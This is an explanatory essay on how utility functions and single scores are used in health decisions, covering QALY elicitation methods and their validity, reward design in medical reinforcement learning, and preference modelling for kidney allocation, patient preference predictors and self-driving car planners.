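The standard gamble applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, with full health and death as the two extremes. Suppose someone can live for ten years with chronic back pain, or have a treatment that will either give them ten years in full health or kill them at once. If they find the two options equally good when the treatment has a 70 per cent chance of success, back pain gets a weight of 0.7.

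The time trade-off leaves out the risk. The person says how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with back pain. If the answer is six, the weight is 6/10, or 0.6.

Some people would rather die at once than spend ten years in a very bad state. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* describes a common way to value such states, which adds ten years in full health before the ten bad ones. If someone finds these 20 years as good as seven years in full health, the ten bad years cancel out three of the healthy ones, so each bad year has a weight of −3/10, or −0.3.

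In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between two lives that differ in health and length. Analysts then fit utilities to the choices, much as they would fit a reward model. Suppose the best fit adds 0.4 for each year of life and subtracts 0.1 for each year with severe trouble walking. A year in that state then adds 0.3, so its weight is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

Many of these studies describe health with the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire with five levels of severity for each of five kinds of problem, including mobility and pain. That makes 3,125 possible states, too many to ask about one by one, so analysts estimate a deduction for each level and add them up. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* derived values for all 3,125 states from the choices of 1,799 people.

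The methods can give the same health state different weights. In *The Validity of QALYs*, Bleichrodt and Johannesson used both the standard gamble and the time trade-off with 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam. One state, ten years of frequent moderate to severe pain with limits on work and leisure, had an average weight of 0.70 with the gamble and 0.59 with the trade-off. This 0.11 difference is larger than the 0.08 that would bring treatment A level with B.

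### Three conditions and how people meet them

In *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status*, Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980) worked out when a utility function for health takes this simple form. They had heart and kidney disease in mind, where the best treatment may depend on how a patient trades length of life against health. QALYs represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and three further conditions.

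- Independence: the person's ranking of gambles over health does not depend on how long they will live, and their ranking of gambles over length of life does not depend on their health.
- Constant proportional trade-off: someone who would give up 4 years out of 10 for full health would also give up 12 out of 30.
- Risk neutrality: a gamble over life years is exactly as good as its average length for certain.

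Independence implies that the standard gamble gives a health state the same weight however long it lasts. Among Bleichrodt and Johannesson's students, the average weight for a milder state was 0.90 when it lasted ten years and 0.85 when it lasted 30. Only 13 per cent of all the students gave exactly the same weight for both lengths.

The constant proportional trade-off condition did better. The average trade-off weight for the milder state was 0.79 over ten years and 0.78 over 30, and for the worse state it was 0.59 over both periods. Only 23 per cent of students met the condition exactly, but the others deviated from it in each direction about equally often.

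When the researchers allowed for imprecise answers, 76 per cent of students satisfied independence and 90 per cent satisfied the constant proportional trade-off. Most of this increase came from students who had given a single number, to which the researchers assigned a margin of error. If we use only the ranges that students themselves gave, the figures are 18 and 37 per cent.

Those ranges may also include lengths of healthy life that students could not compare with the time in poor health. Students could mark every length they found hard to compare, but the instructions told them to use the symbol for indifference. If a student marked everything from five to seven years, these could not all be ties, because five healthy years would then be as good as seven. Two utility functions, with weights of 0.5 and 0.7, would describe this student better than one function with a weight of 0.6.

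People may also give a constant proportion because they apply a simple proportional rule, even when their preferences do not meet the condition, as Dolan and Stalmeier warn in *The validity of time trade-off values in calculating QALYs*. Bleichrodt and Johannesson compared separate groups of students to check that the students were not just repeating earlier answers, but both groups could have used the same rule.

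Other studies disagree about whether the condition holds. In *The time horizon matters*, 101 people gave a moderate health state an average trade-off weight of 0.74 over ten years but 0.68 over a period based on life expectancy. The review *Time trade-off* reports that weights often vary with the length of time, but in no consistent direction.

### Early years count for more

Risk neutrality is the most important of the three conditions. Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, proved that it implies the other two if all health states are equally good when a person has no time left to live.

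If someone is risk neutral about length of life in every state of health, their utility for T years in state Q is linear in T, so it can be written as C(Q) + V(Q) × T. At T = 0 the state of health makes no difference, so C(Q) must be the same for every state, and we can set it to zero. That leaves V(Q) × T, which is the QALY formula.

Most people are not risk neutral about their own survival. Bleichrodt and Pinto, in *The Validity of QALYs Under Non-Expected Utility*, cite a 1994 study of testicular cancer patients. The median patient valued four years in good health the same as a coin toss between ten years and immediate death, although the toss averages five years.

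This could mean that early years are worth more than later ones. But a person who values every year equally would give the same answer if they treated a 50 per cent chance as 40 per cent. Bleichrodt and Pinto therefore designed a test that works however people treat probabilities.

Students imagined that they had one of two equally likely diseases, A or B. The first treatment would give them 55 years of life if they had A and none if they had B. The second would give them 45 years with A and t years with B. Each student chose the t that made the two treatments equally good. In the next question, that value of t replaced the zero, and the student chose a new, larger t. Each increase in t makes up for the same loss of ten years, so all the increases must be worth the same to the student.

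The median answers for years in good health were 2.3, 5.1, 8.2, 12.3, 17.3 and 22.6, so the first 2.3 years were worth as much as the 5.3 years from 17.3 to 22.6. When the question was about good health, 59 per cent of students gave more weight to early years, compared with 75 per cent for life with back pain and 78 per cent for life with migraine. The curves for the three states did not differ significantly, which supports the assumption that how people value length of life does not depend on their state of health.

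In good health, the median student's utility grew roughly in proportion to T^0.72. If the weights for A, B and C came from standard gambles, using this curve instead of a straight line gives them scores of 7.6, 10.6 and 8.1, so C now ranks above A. If a person has complete preferences that follow this curve, the straight line is a specification error, and Bleichrodt and Pinto recommend a curved formula. For the first patient, however, neither ranking of A and C is right, and by choosing a curve, the analyst ranks two options that the patient has not ranked.

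The curve also helps explain why the standard gamble gives higher weights than the time trade-off. If six healthy years are as good as ten with back pain, the trade-off gives back pain a weight of 0.6. But with this curve, six healthy years have about 69 per cent of the utility of ten healthy years, so the gamble gives a weight of about 0.69. Someone who values the early years most has more to lose from immediate death, so they will accept less risk of it.

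### When more time makes life worse

For any given health state, the QALY formula treats either every extra month as good or every extra month as bad. Sutherland, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues (1982), in *Attitudes Toward Quality of Survival*, asked health professionals about living for set periods in various states of illness. More of them preferred immediate death when the period was longer or the state was worse. They seemed to have a "maximal endurable time" for a state, after which they no longer wanted to survive longer.

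The QALY formula can't represent the preferences of a patient who would value the first 12 months on a ventilator but find every month after that a burden. A positive weight makes all the months good, and a negative weight makes them all bad. Bleichrodt and Pinto's curve has the same problem because utility still rises with time in any state with a positive weight. A more flexible single function could represent these preferences by rising for 12 months and then falling.

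The usual ten-year questions can harm this patient. If the patient prefers immediate death to ten years on a ventilator, life on a ventilator gets a negative weight. A decision aid would then rank six months on a ventilator below immediate death, although the patient wants those six months.

The situation people imagine also affects whether they value a health state as worse than being dead. *Does context matter?* compared how people valued EQ-5D-5L states with and without a description of palliative care, in which the person had three months to live and limited support.

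| Country | States worse than dead, no context | States worse than dead, palliative care |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 15.5% | 32.5% |
| Ireland | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| UK | 12.2% | 24.6% |

A weight from a general survey may be wrong for people near the end of life. The zero point of the scale is also uncertain. Pullenayegum, Jonker and colleagues warn in *Immediate Death* that people may interpret "immediate death" in different ways, and recommend defining zero as a life of no further duration.

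### Patients who trade and patients who refuse

An average weight can also hide large differences between people. In *Speech and survival*, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) studied the choice between surgery and radiation for cancer of the larynx. About 60 per cent of patients survived three years after surgery, but they lost normal speech. Radiation preserved normal or nearly normal speech, but only 30 to 40 per cent of patients survived that long.

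McNeil and colleagues interviewed 37 healthy volunteers (12 firefighters and 25 managers). About 20 per cent would have chosen radiation to keep their voices. A rough calculation can count only three-year survival, taken as 35 per cent with radiation and 60 per cent with surgery. Radiation is then the better choice for anyone who gives life without normal speech a weight below 35/60, or 0.58. A hospital that used an average weight of, say, 0.8 would recommend surgery to everyone.

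That would be a specification error, because a separate weight for each patient would correct it. Finding the right weight is harder. In *Speech and Survival*, correspondence about the study, Wise, Fried and colleagues objected that none of the volunteers had the disease, so their answers might not apply to people who did.

Some people refuse to give up any years of life for better health. Three of the students in Bleichrodt and Johannesson's study refused. In *Acute and chronic impact of cardiovascular events on health state utilities*, 13 per cent of 200 participants would not give up any time to avoid the lasting effects of a stroke.

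For these people, who would not give up any time to be well, the time trade-off gives the condition a weight of 1, the same as full health. That is right for someone who does not mind the condition, but not for someone who would much rather be well and still puts survival first. A weight of 1 implies that ten years with the effects of a stroke are as good as ten years in full health, although this person prefers full health. Any weight below 1 implies that they would give up some time to be well, which they would not do. No weight fits, because the person gives length of life strict priority over health.

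Perhaps few people have such preferences. Someone who will not trade any of the time on offer might still trade a single day. Bleichrodt and Johannesson also note that some earlier studies found this refusal only when people had a short time to live.

### How many constants does a utility function need?

Multi-attribute utility theory offers more flexible formulas than the QALY. Suppose m is months of life divided by 60, f is functioning divided by 100, and utility rises steadily with each. If the person's ranking of gambles over either one does not depend on the level of the other, the general formula is

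u = k₁m + k₂f + k₁₂mf.

The QALY calculation at the start keeps only the last term. In general, k₂ should be zero, because functioning is worth nothing to someone with no time to live. If 60 months of full functioning has a utility of 1, then k₁ + k₁₂ = 1.

Treatment A has m = 1 and f = 0.4, and B has m = 0.6 and f = 0.8, so A ranks above B exactly when k₁ is greater than 1/6. Because k₁ is the weight for life at functioning 0, the ranking depends on how good life would be for someone who could do nothing without help. When we used the functioning score as the weight, we assumed that such a life would be no better than being dead.

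With n criteria, the general formula needs 2ⁿ − 1 constants, which is 3 for two criteria, 31 for the five in the EQ-5D-5L and 1,023 for ten. Ha and Haddawy (1999) report in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* that analysts usually abandon this formula when there are more than three criteria.

If a person can judge gambles over any group of criteria without regard to the others, a sum or a product with one constant per criterion is enough to combine the criteria into one number. Ha and Haddawy have the impression that analysts often assume this kind of independence even when the evidence is against it, because they would otherwise have to ask too many questions. A sum is the simplest choice, but it cannot represent, for example, that pain is harder to bear for someone who also cannot walk.

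Ha and Haddawy suggest leaving the constants open instead. Each comparison the patient can make rules out some values, and the program follows the same unanimity rule, rejecting a treatment only when another is better for every remaining value. If each criterion has finitely many levels, a finite set of utility functions is enough, and the patient can leave A and B unranked.

### Dividing a budget

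A health service has to divide its budget even if nobody can rank the options. Suppose it can afford either a drug that gives 100 people half a QALY each (50 in total) or an operation that gives ten people four QALYs each (40 in total). If the service required every patient to agree, it could not rank the two, because each group would prefer its own treatment. *Utilities and Quality-Adjusted Life Years* describes making such choices as the purpose of QALYs, which sum up a group's total improvement in health.

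Explicit weights also let other people check the decision. They can work out that A would rank above B at a weight above 0.48, then ask whether 0.4 was right. A committee that decides without stating weights still trades length of life against quality, but others can't see the rate it uses.

The most serious objection is that maximising QALYs can disadvantage disabled people. Suppose two people need the same operation to save their lives, and each would then live for ten years. One has a permanent disability, so each year of their life is counted as 0.6 of a year in full health. Saving that person adds 6 QALYs, while saving the other, who would be in full health, adds 10, so a service that maximised QALYs would treat the disabled person second.

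Changing the weight cannot solve this. A weight of 1 would count the two lives equally, but curing the disability would then add nothing, because a cure adds 1 minus the weight for each year of life. Many people think both that the two lives deserve equal priority and that a cure would be worth paying for. No single weight can express both judgements, so this is a representation failure.

Governments have responded differently. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service, uses the cost per QALY to judge whether treatments are good value. In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. The ban also covers similar measures that value a life less because of a disability.

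A health service could instead keep two scores, one for years of life gained and one for improvements in health. Saving either person would then count for ten years, and a cure would still have value. But the service would need another rule for choosing between a treatment that saves more years and one that improves health more.

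## What happens when treatment and allocation algorithms optimise one score?

Programs that learn to treat patients or allocate organs also maximise a score, but their trade-offs are harder to find than the weight in a QALY. These trade-offs may come from the choice of reward, the hospital records or the way researchers questioned the public. When such a program gives bad advice, the cause may be a representation failure, a specification error or poor data, and each needs a different remedy.

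### Learning doses from survival

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the "AI Clinician", a program that learned doses from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions.

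1. They divided each record into four-hour steps and sorted patients' measurements into 750 typical states.
2. They sorted the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gave 25 possible combinations.
3. From the records, they estimated how often each combination led from one state to another.
4. They set a reward of 100 for a patient who was alive after 90 days and −100 for one who was not. The program then worked backwards to find the combination with the highest expected reward in each state.

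In a separate set of records, death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the program would have chosen. But those patients may have differed from the others in ways the records do not show. In guidelines published in 2019, Omer Gottesman and colleagues asked whether such programs have access to everything that influences a doctor's decision.

Suppose 200 patients fall into the same state, but half are more severely ill in a way that only their doctors can see. The doctors give a vasopressor mostly to that half.

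| | Survive without the drug | Survive with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Severely ill | 10 of 20 | 48 of 80 |
| All patients | 82 of 100 | 66 of 100 |

The drug makes no difference to the mildly ill and raises survival among the severely ill from 50 to 60 per cent. A program given only the bottom row would estimate that the drug lowers survival by 16 percentage points. A better reward or a second utility function would not correct this error, because it comes from the data.

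Gottesman and colleagues also asked how many patients an evaluation effectively depends on. A three-day record contains 18 four-hour steps. If a doctor's dose matches the program's 70 per cent of the time, independently at each step, only about 16 patients in 10,000 will have received the program's treatment throughout.

The reward can also be wrong, since it gives the same 100 points whether a patient recovers fully or needs dialysis for life. For a patient who cares about the difference, this is a specification error, because a single utility function could give the two outcomes different values. Some researchers still use this kind of reward. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) uses a single reward at the end of each patient's record, 1 for survival and −1 for death.

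### Rewards with several parts

A reward given only at the end also makes learning difficult, because it doesn't show which of the 18 decisions mattered. *TECM* (2025), a study of heparin treatment for surgical sepsis, argues that rewards based only on the final result are not enough in medicine.

Many researchers therefore add feedback from the SOFA score, which gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, with more points for worse function. In *medDreamer* (2025), the reward during treatment has three parts, with weights that clinicians set in advance:

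- a fixed amount for each step in which the SOFA score stays the same and is above zero
- an amount proportional to the change in the SOFA score
- an amount that depends on the change in lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

Another reward, given at the end, depends on whether the patient survives. The weights determine, for example, how much extra organ damage during treatment is acceptable for a slightly better chance of survival.

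The lactate part of the reward can be higher for a patient whose lactate jumps and then returns to its starting level than for one whose lactate never moved, which its designers probably did not intend. It uses the function tanh, which squeezes every change into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the weight makes rises lower the reward and falls raise it, and a patient's lactate jumps by 2 in one step, then falls by 1 in each of the next two. The rise subtracts tanh(2), or 0.96, while the two falls add 2 × tanh(1), or 1.52. How often this would change a dose depends on the size of the other parts.

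There is a way to give step-by-step feedback without changing which treatment is best. Let Φ be a number that describes how well the patient is doing. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that we can safely add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at each step, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, these additions sum to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. As long as Φ has the same value at the end of every record, no treatment can change that sum. Functions such as Φ are called potential functions, and *medR* (2026) uses potential functions to design rewards for three intensive-care tasks, including sepsis.

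SOFA itself causes a more serious problem. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the score's cardiovascular part depends on the vasopressor dose, so it reflects the treatment as well as the patient's condition. In the standard version, low blood pressure without drugs scores 1 point, while a high dose of noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, scores 4. Starting that dose adds 3 points even if the patient's blood pressure returns to normal.

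This makes sense when doctors use the score to describe how ill someone is, since only very ill patients need high doses. But a program that optimises the score has an incentive to withhold the drug. Whether it would do so depends on how much the other organs' scores worsen while blood pressure stays low. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) subtracts an additional penalty for vasopressor use. A penalty is reasonable because too much of the drug can be harmful, but its size also affects how low the program will let blood pressure go.

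These are specification errors, or at least risks of them, because a different formula could remove them. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) takes the objective from clinical narratives instead of a fixed formula. That may capture more of what doctors consider important, but a doctor's account may not reflect the patient's priorities.

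The evidence of harm here is indirect because these programs learned from past records or simulated patients. Such data can show that a recommendation is strange, but not what would happen to someone who received it.

### One trade-off for every patient

A reward with several parts is still one utility function, because the program adds the parts together. Research on schizophrenia has instead kept the outcomes separate. Much of it uses data from CATIE, an 18-month trial of antipsychotic drugs. Patients who stopped taking their first drug could move to a second phase. Those who stopped because of side effects entered the "tolerability" arm, and those whose drug did not work entered the "efficacy" arm.

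Fitted Q-iteration can learn a sequence of treatments from such data by working backwards. It first predicts the final outcome of each second drug for a patient with a given history. It then predicts the final outcome of each first drug, assuming that the patient will get the best second drug.

The standard method needs a single outcome. In 2012, Daniel Lizotte, Michael Bowling and Susan Murphy extended it to several. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) lists the outcomes as symptom reduction, side effects and quality of life. With two outcomes, such as symptoms and body weight, the score is

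δ × symptoms + (1 − δ) × body weight,

where both outcomes use scales on which higher is better, and δ is a number from 0 to 1. The method finds the best drug for every δ at once. This is possible because each second drug's predicted score follows a straight line as δ changes, so the program only has to find where the lines cross.

*Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, 2012) compares olanzapine with three other drugs as a group in the tolerability arm. For a typical patient, olanzapine was 6.5 percentile points better on symptoms and 8.0 points worse on body mass index, a measure of weight for height. If a score gives symptoms a weight of δ and body mass index a weight of 1 − δ, olanzapine scores higher when 6.5δ is greater than 8.0(1 − δ), or when δ is above about 0.55. A clinic that used a δ of 0.5 for everyone would give typical patients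 another drug, while one that used 0.6 would give them all olanzapine.

If patients have different but definite values of δ, using one value for everyone is a specification error. The data are also uncertain, so even a patient who knows their own δ exactly may not know which drug suits it. The margin of error for olanzapine's benefit on symptoms runs from about 0 to 13 points, so the true switching point could be anywhere from about 0.38 to 1.

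*Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* notes that Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy's method assumes that the patient's true score is a weighted sum of the outcomes and that the same weights guide every later choice. The second assumption may fail if, for example, a patient gains 15 kilograms on the first drug and then cares more about body weight.

*Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2023) infers each patient's trade-off from what they report, including their satisfaction with treatment. Its test used simulated data modelled on the first phase of CATIE, with about 200 patients at a time. The method could correct the error of using one δ for everyone, but it still assumes that each patient has a definite trade-off.

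### When the rule returns two drugs

Laber and colleagues ask only how large a difference in each outcome would matter to a clinician, instead of asking for δ. They use 5 points for both symptoms and body mass index. Their rule returns a single treatment if it is at least 5 points better on one outcome and less than 5 points worse on the other. If neither treatment passes this test, the rule returns both, and the doctor and patient choose.

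| Arm of the trial | Comparison | What the rule returned |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerability (295 patients) | Olanzapine or another drug | Both, for every patient |
| Efficacy (56 patients) | Clozapine or another drug | Clozapine for most patients, both for about the leanest quarter |

In the efficacy arm, clozapine was about 19 points better on symptoms for a typical patient and only 2 points worse on body mass index. Its predicted disadvantage on body mass index was greater for leaner patients and exceeded 5 points for about a quarter of them. How often the two outcomes conflict therefore depends on the drugs, the patients and the 5-point threshold. With a 7-point threshold, a typical patient in the tolerability arm would no longer have both options, because the rule would not count olanzapine's 6.5-point benefit and would reject the drug.

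In the first phase of the trial, the rule must also account for the second drug, which doctors have not yet chosen. Laber and colleagues found 61,659 ways doctors could choose second drugs while following the rule. They kept a first drug if it was acceptable under at least one of them. This is cautious, but it tends to leave more options open at the start of treatment, when doctors may most want guidance.

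A rule may return both treatments because the outcomes conflict or because the treatments are nearly tied. Laber and colleagues also applied the rule to a depression trial that compared a drug alone with the same drug plus therapy. For patients with poor scores for everyday functioning and low sleep scores, adding therapy made little difference to either outcome, so the rule returned both treatments. Such a patient might reasonably skip the therapy, which required up to two clinic visits a week. A patient choosing between fewer symptoms and less weight gain has a harder decision, so a decision aid should distinguish conflicts from near-ties.

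The threshold has another consequence if we apply the rule to each pair of three drugs.

| Drug | Symptoms | Body weight |
|---|---|---|
| J | 50 | 50 |
| K | 55 | 46 |
| L | 60 | 42 |

K beats J because it is 5 points better on symptoms and only 4 points worse on weight. L beats K for the same reason. But L is 8 points worse than J on weight, so the rule returns both when only L and J are available. No set of utility functions can reproduce these rankings by unanimity, because if every function ranked K above J and L above K, every function would also rank L above J. When all three drugs are available, only L is unbeaten, yet J becomes acceptable if K runs out, even though the rule had already rejected K.

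Despite this flaw, returning both drugs can be safer than guessing a trade-off. Laber and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated patients with many values of δ. When the outcomes conflicted for only 10 per cent of patients, a fixed weighted sum worked well unless its weights were badly wrong. When they conflicted for 45 or 80 per cent, even slightly wrong weights could give results nearly as bad as those of a doctor who always picked the worse of the treatments returned. A doctor who picked the better one 75 per cent of the time did reasonably well whatever the patient's δ. The 75 per cent is an assumption, and the advantage would shrink if doctors judged their patients' priorities less well.

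The analysis of CATIE used no data on how patients would trade symptoms against weight. The result for the 295 patients shows that the drugs' effects on symptoms and weight conflict, but many of those patients may have had a firm preference between the two.

### Turning public opinion into kidney scores

Some people who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. A kidney exchange matches such pairs so that each donor gives to another pair's patient. A computer usually searches for the matching with the most transplants, but several matchings may tie.

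In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used public opinion to break these ties. They first asked 100 people which features of a patient should count, and chose the three most popular: age, health-related behaviour and general health. They gave each feature two levels, which made eight patient profiles. Another 289 people then chose who should get a kidney in each of the 28 possible pairs of profiles.

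The researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the 8,092 answers, with scores scaled so that a profile's chance of being picked is its share of the pair's total. Here are five of the scores:

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
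| 70 | One drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The top two scores imply that 81 per cent of people would choose the first profile over the second. Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not mean saving the first patient is more than four times as important. The scores measure how widely people agree on a choice, not how much they think is at stake.

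For this reason, the program gives the number of transplants strict priority over the scores. It finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the matching with the highest total score among those that reach it. Transplants, unlike crash risks, come in whole numbers, so exact ties are common and the scores affect which matching is chosen.

Adding scores still assumes that the size of the gaps between them is meaningful. Suppose one matching saves the patients with the highest and lowest scores in the table, and another saves those with the second and third highest. The totals are 1.003 and 0.339, so the program picks the first matching. Freedman and colleagues also tried nearly equal scores that kept the profiles in the same order. With those scores, the totals are 1.993 and 1.997, so the program would pick the second matching. In their simulations, however, the change made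 very little difference to how often each profile got a kidney.

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years each and found that breaking ties by score changed which pairs were matched. The program matched about 62 per cent of pairs with or without the scores, but with them it matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. The effect fell mainly on pairs with blood types that are hard to match. An older patient in such a pair could wait much longer, even though the scores only break ties. The patients were simulated, and the researchers advise against using their scores in a real exchange.

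### Asking the same question on ten days

Freedman and colleagues questioned each person once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to complete up to ten sessions in two weeks, with 60 kidney decisions in each. Six decisions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order.

Their larger study analysed answers from 52 people. When almost everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, people gave their own usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. On three controversial pairs, they did so 86 to 88 per cent of the time. On questions like these, a one-day survey would therefore record an answer that differs from the person's usual one for about one person in seven or eight. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

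Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes, since people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. The number of features they had to consider does not seem to explain the changes either, since the patients in one uncontroversial pair differed in five ways, as did those in all three controversial pairs. In that uncontroversial pair, however, almost every feature favoured the same patient.

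Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a weighted sum to each person's answers. People changed their minds more often when the two patients had similar totals. As with other forced choices, either random errors or weights that vary from day to day could produce this pattern.

Part of the instability comes from having too little data. When the researchers fitted a separate, flexible model to each session, two models of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients. They then repeated the exercise with artificial answers generated by a fixed rule, and the models agreed on only 89 per cent. So more than half of the disagreement would appear even for a perfectly consistent person. Asking more questions would reduce this part, but not the part that comes from people changing their minds.

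### Thresholds, changing weights and doubt

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the public about how they reach these decisions. Ten of them used thresholds or otherwise did not count a feature in proportion to its size. For example, some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. A weighted sum that uses the number of dependents cannot represent this, because it adds as much for the second dependent as for the first. A more flexible utility function can add points for the first dependent only.

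Other interviewees weighted a feature differently depending on the rest of the patient's profile. Two said having children should count only if the children, or the patient, were young. A single utility function can represent this too, by giving extra points for the combination.

A harder case arises when the weight depends on who the other patient is. One interviewee looked first at the years of life each patient would gain and considered dependents only if those years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and three patients need a kidney:

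| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 |
| Second | 14 | 1 |
| Third | 18 | 0 |

The first patient beats the second, and the second beats the third, because in each pair the years are close and the preferred patient has more dependents. But the third beats the first because they have eight more years. The threshold rule for the self-driving car produces the same kind of cycle, which no utility function can represent. However, each interviewee compared only three pairs, so the study cannot show whether anyone would really make cyclic choices.

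Six of the 20 interviewees expressed doubt about their judgements, and four changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature should count. One interviewee chose a patient and then added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A data set of choices would record that answer the same way as a confident one.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that learns thresholds and changing weights. It converts each feature into points, using a curve that can depend on another feature, then adds up the points. They tested a separate model for each of 55 people from the ten-session experiments. In the larger group, it predicted 90 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 89 per cent for a weighted sum. For artificial decision-makers who followed rules like those in the interviews,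 it predicted 89 per cent correctly, compared with 85 per cent for the weighted sum.

A weighted sum therefore predicts most of these choices almost as well, even though it misdescribes how some people make them. The new model's main advantage is that a person can look at its curves and object to them. For instance, one participant's curves showed that years of life mattered only when a patient had no dependents.

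The model still gives each patient a single score. Cousins and colleagues prove that this follows from three assumptions: the order in which the patients appear does not matter, the chance of choosing x over z can be calculated from the chances of choosing x over y and y over z, and every probability between 0 and 1 occurs for some pair. Such a score can represent thresholds within one patient's profile, but it cannot represent the interviewee's rule about close years or leave two patients unranked. Both limits are representation failures.

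### Predicting what an unconscious patient would want

A program may also have to estimate the preferences of someone who can no longer state them. When patients cannot make decisions, doctors usually ask a surrogate, often a close relative, what the patient would have chosen. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people leave no written instructions, and that existing ones often do not cover the situation that arises.

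In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid called a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values and treatment choices in imagined situations. The predictor would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version that would learn from the patient's own writing and past choices.

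Human surrogates set a modest standard for such programs to beat. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies in which surrogates tried to predict patients' choices. Median agreement was 71 per cent. Accuracy averaged 67 per cent in a 1994 study of 50 pairs of patients and surrogates. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, it averaged 63 per cent but ranged from 17 to 97 per cent, depending on the situation.

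These figures come from imagined illnesses. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that researchers cannot find out what patients want once they are incapacitated, so they compare surrogates' predictions with what patients said beforehand. A predictor trained on surveys would have the same limitation.

Average accuracy can also be misleading. If 70 per cent of patients would refuse a ventilator in some situation, a program that always predicts refusal is right 70 per cent of the time but wrong about every patient who wants the ventilator. Wrongly predicting refusal could end a life that the patient wanted to continue, while wrongly predicting consent could prolong a life that the patient did not want to continue. Choosing a predictor by accuracy alone means counting these errors as equally bad, and patients may disagree.

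Suppose the program reports a 60 per cent chance that a patient would want treatment. If similar people have firm but different wishes, better data about this patient could improve the prediction. But if most of them could not rank the options and picked one only because the survey required an answer, there may be no preference to predict. This possibility matters because, as *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out, these decisions often have no medically superior option and depend on how the patient would weigh different risks and benefits.

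*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for someone else. Twenty-one of them supported the idea of a predictor. The other five would not use one, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen. Many thought surrogates should decide how much a prediction counts. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups.

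*Predicting patient reported outcome measures* adds concerns about autonomy, trust and reproducibility. It also notes that predictors are not yet used in medical decision-making, so these objections concern harm they might cause if adopted. But the errors of human surrogates are already well documented, and a fair trial would compare predictors and surrogates on the same patients.

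## What do the cost functions of self-driving cars say about acceptable risk?

Self-driving cars also choose by a single score, many times a second. Their trajectory planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds, generates many candidate paths and calculates a cost for each. It follows the one with the lowest cost, then repeats the process from the car's new position. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, explains that the cost is usually a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, keeping to the lane and saving energy. Such a cost function is a utility function with the signs reversed, so minimizing the cost is the same as maximizing utility.

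### The price of a minute

Suppose a car catches up with a cyclist on a narrow road. Its planner adds up

- 1 point for each second of delay
- 1,000,000 points times the probability of injuring someone
- 2 points for a swerve that passengers would notice
- 5 points for crossing a solid line.

| Path | Delay (seconds) | Chance of injury (per million) | Swerve | Crosses line | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
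| Stay behind the cyclist | 12 | 1 | No | No | 13 |
| Overtake with a wide gap | 2 | 3 | Yes | Yes | 12 |
| Squeeze past in the lane | 0 | 12 | Yes | No | 14 |

The car overtakes the cyclist with a wide gap. If engineers halve the weight its cost function gives to injury, the car passes closely instead, and if they double the weight, it stays behind the cyclist.

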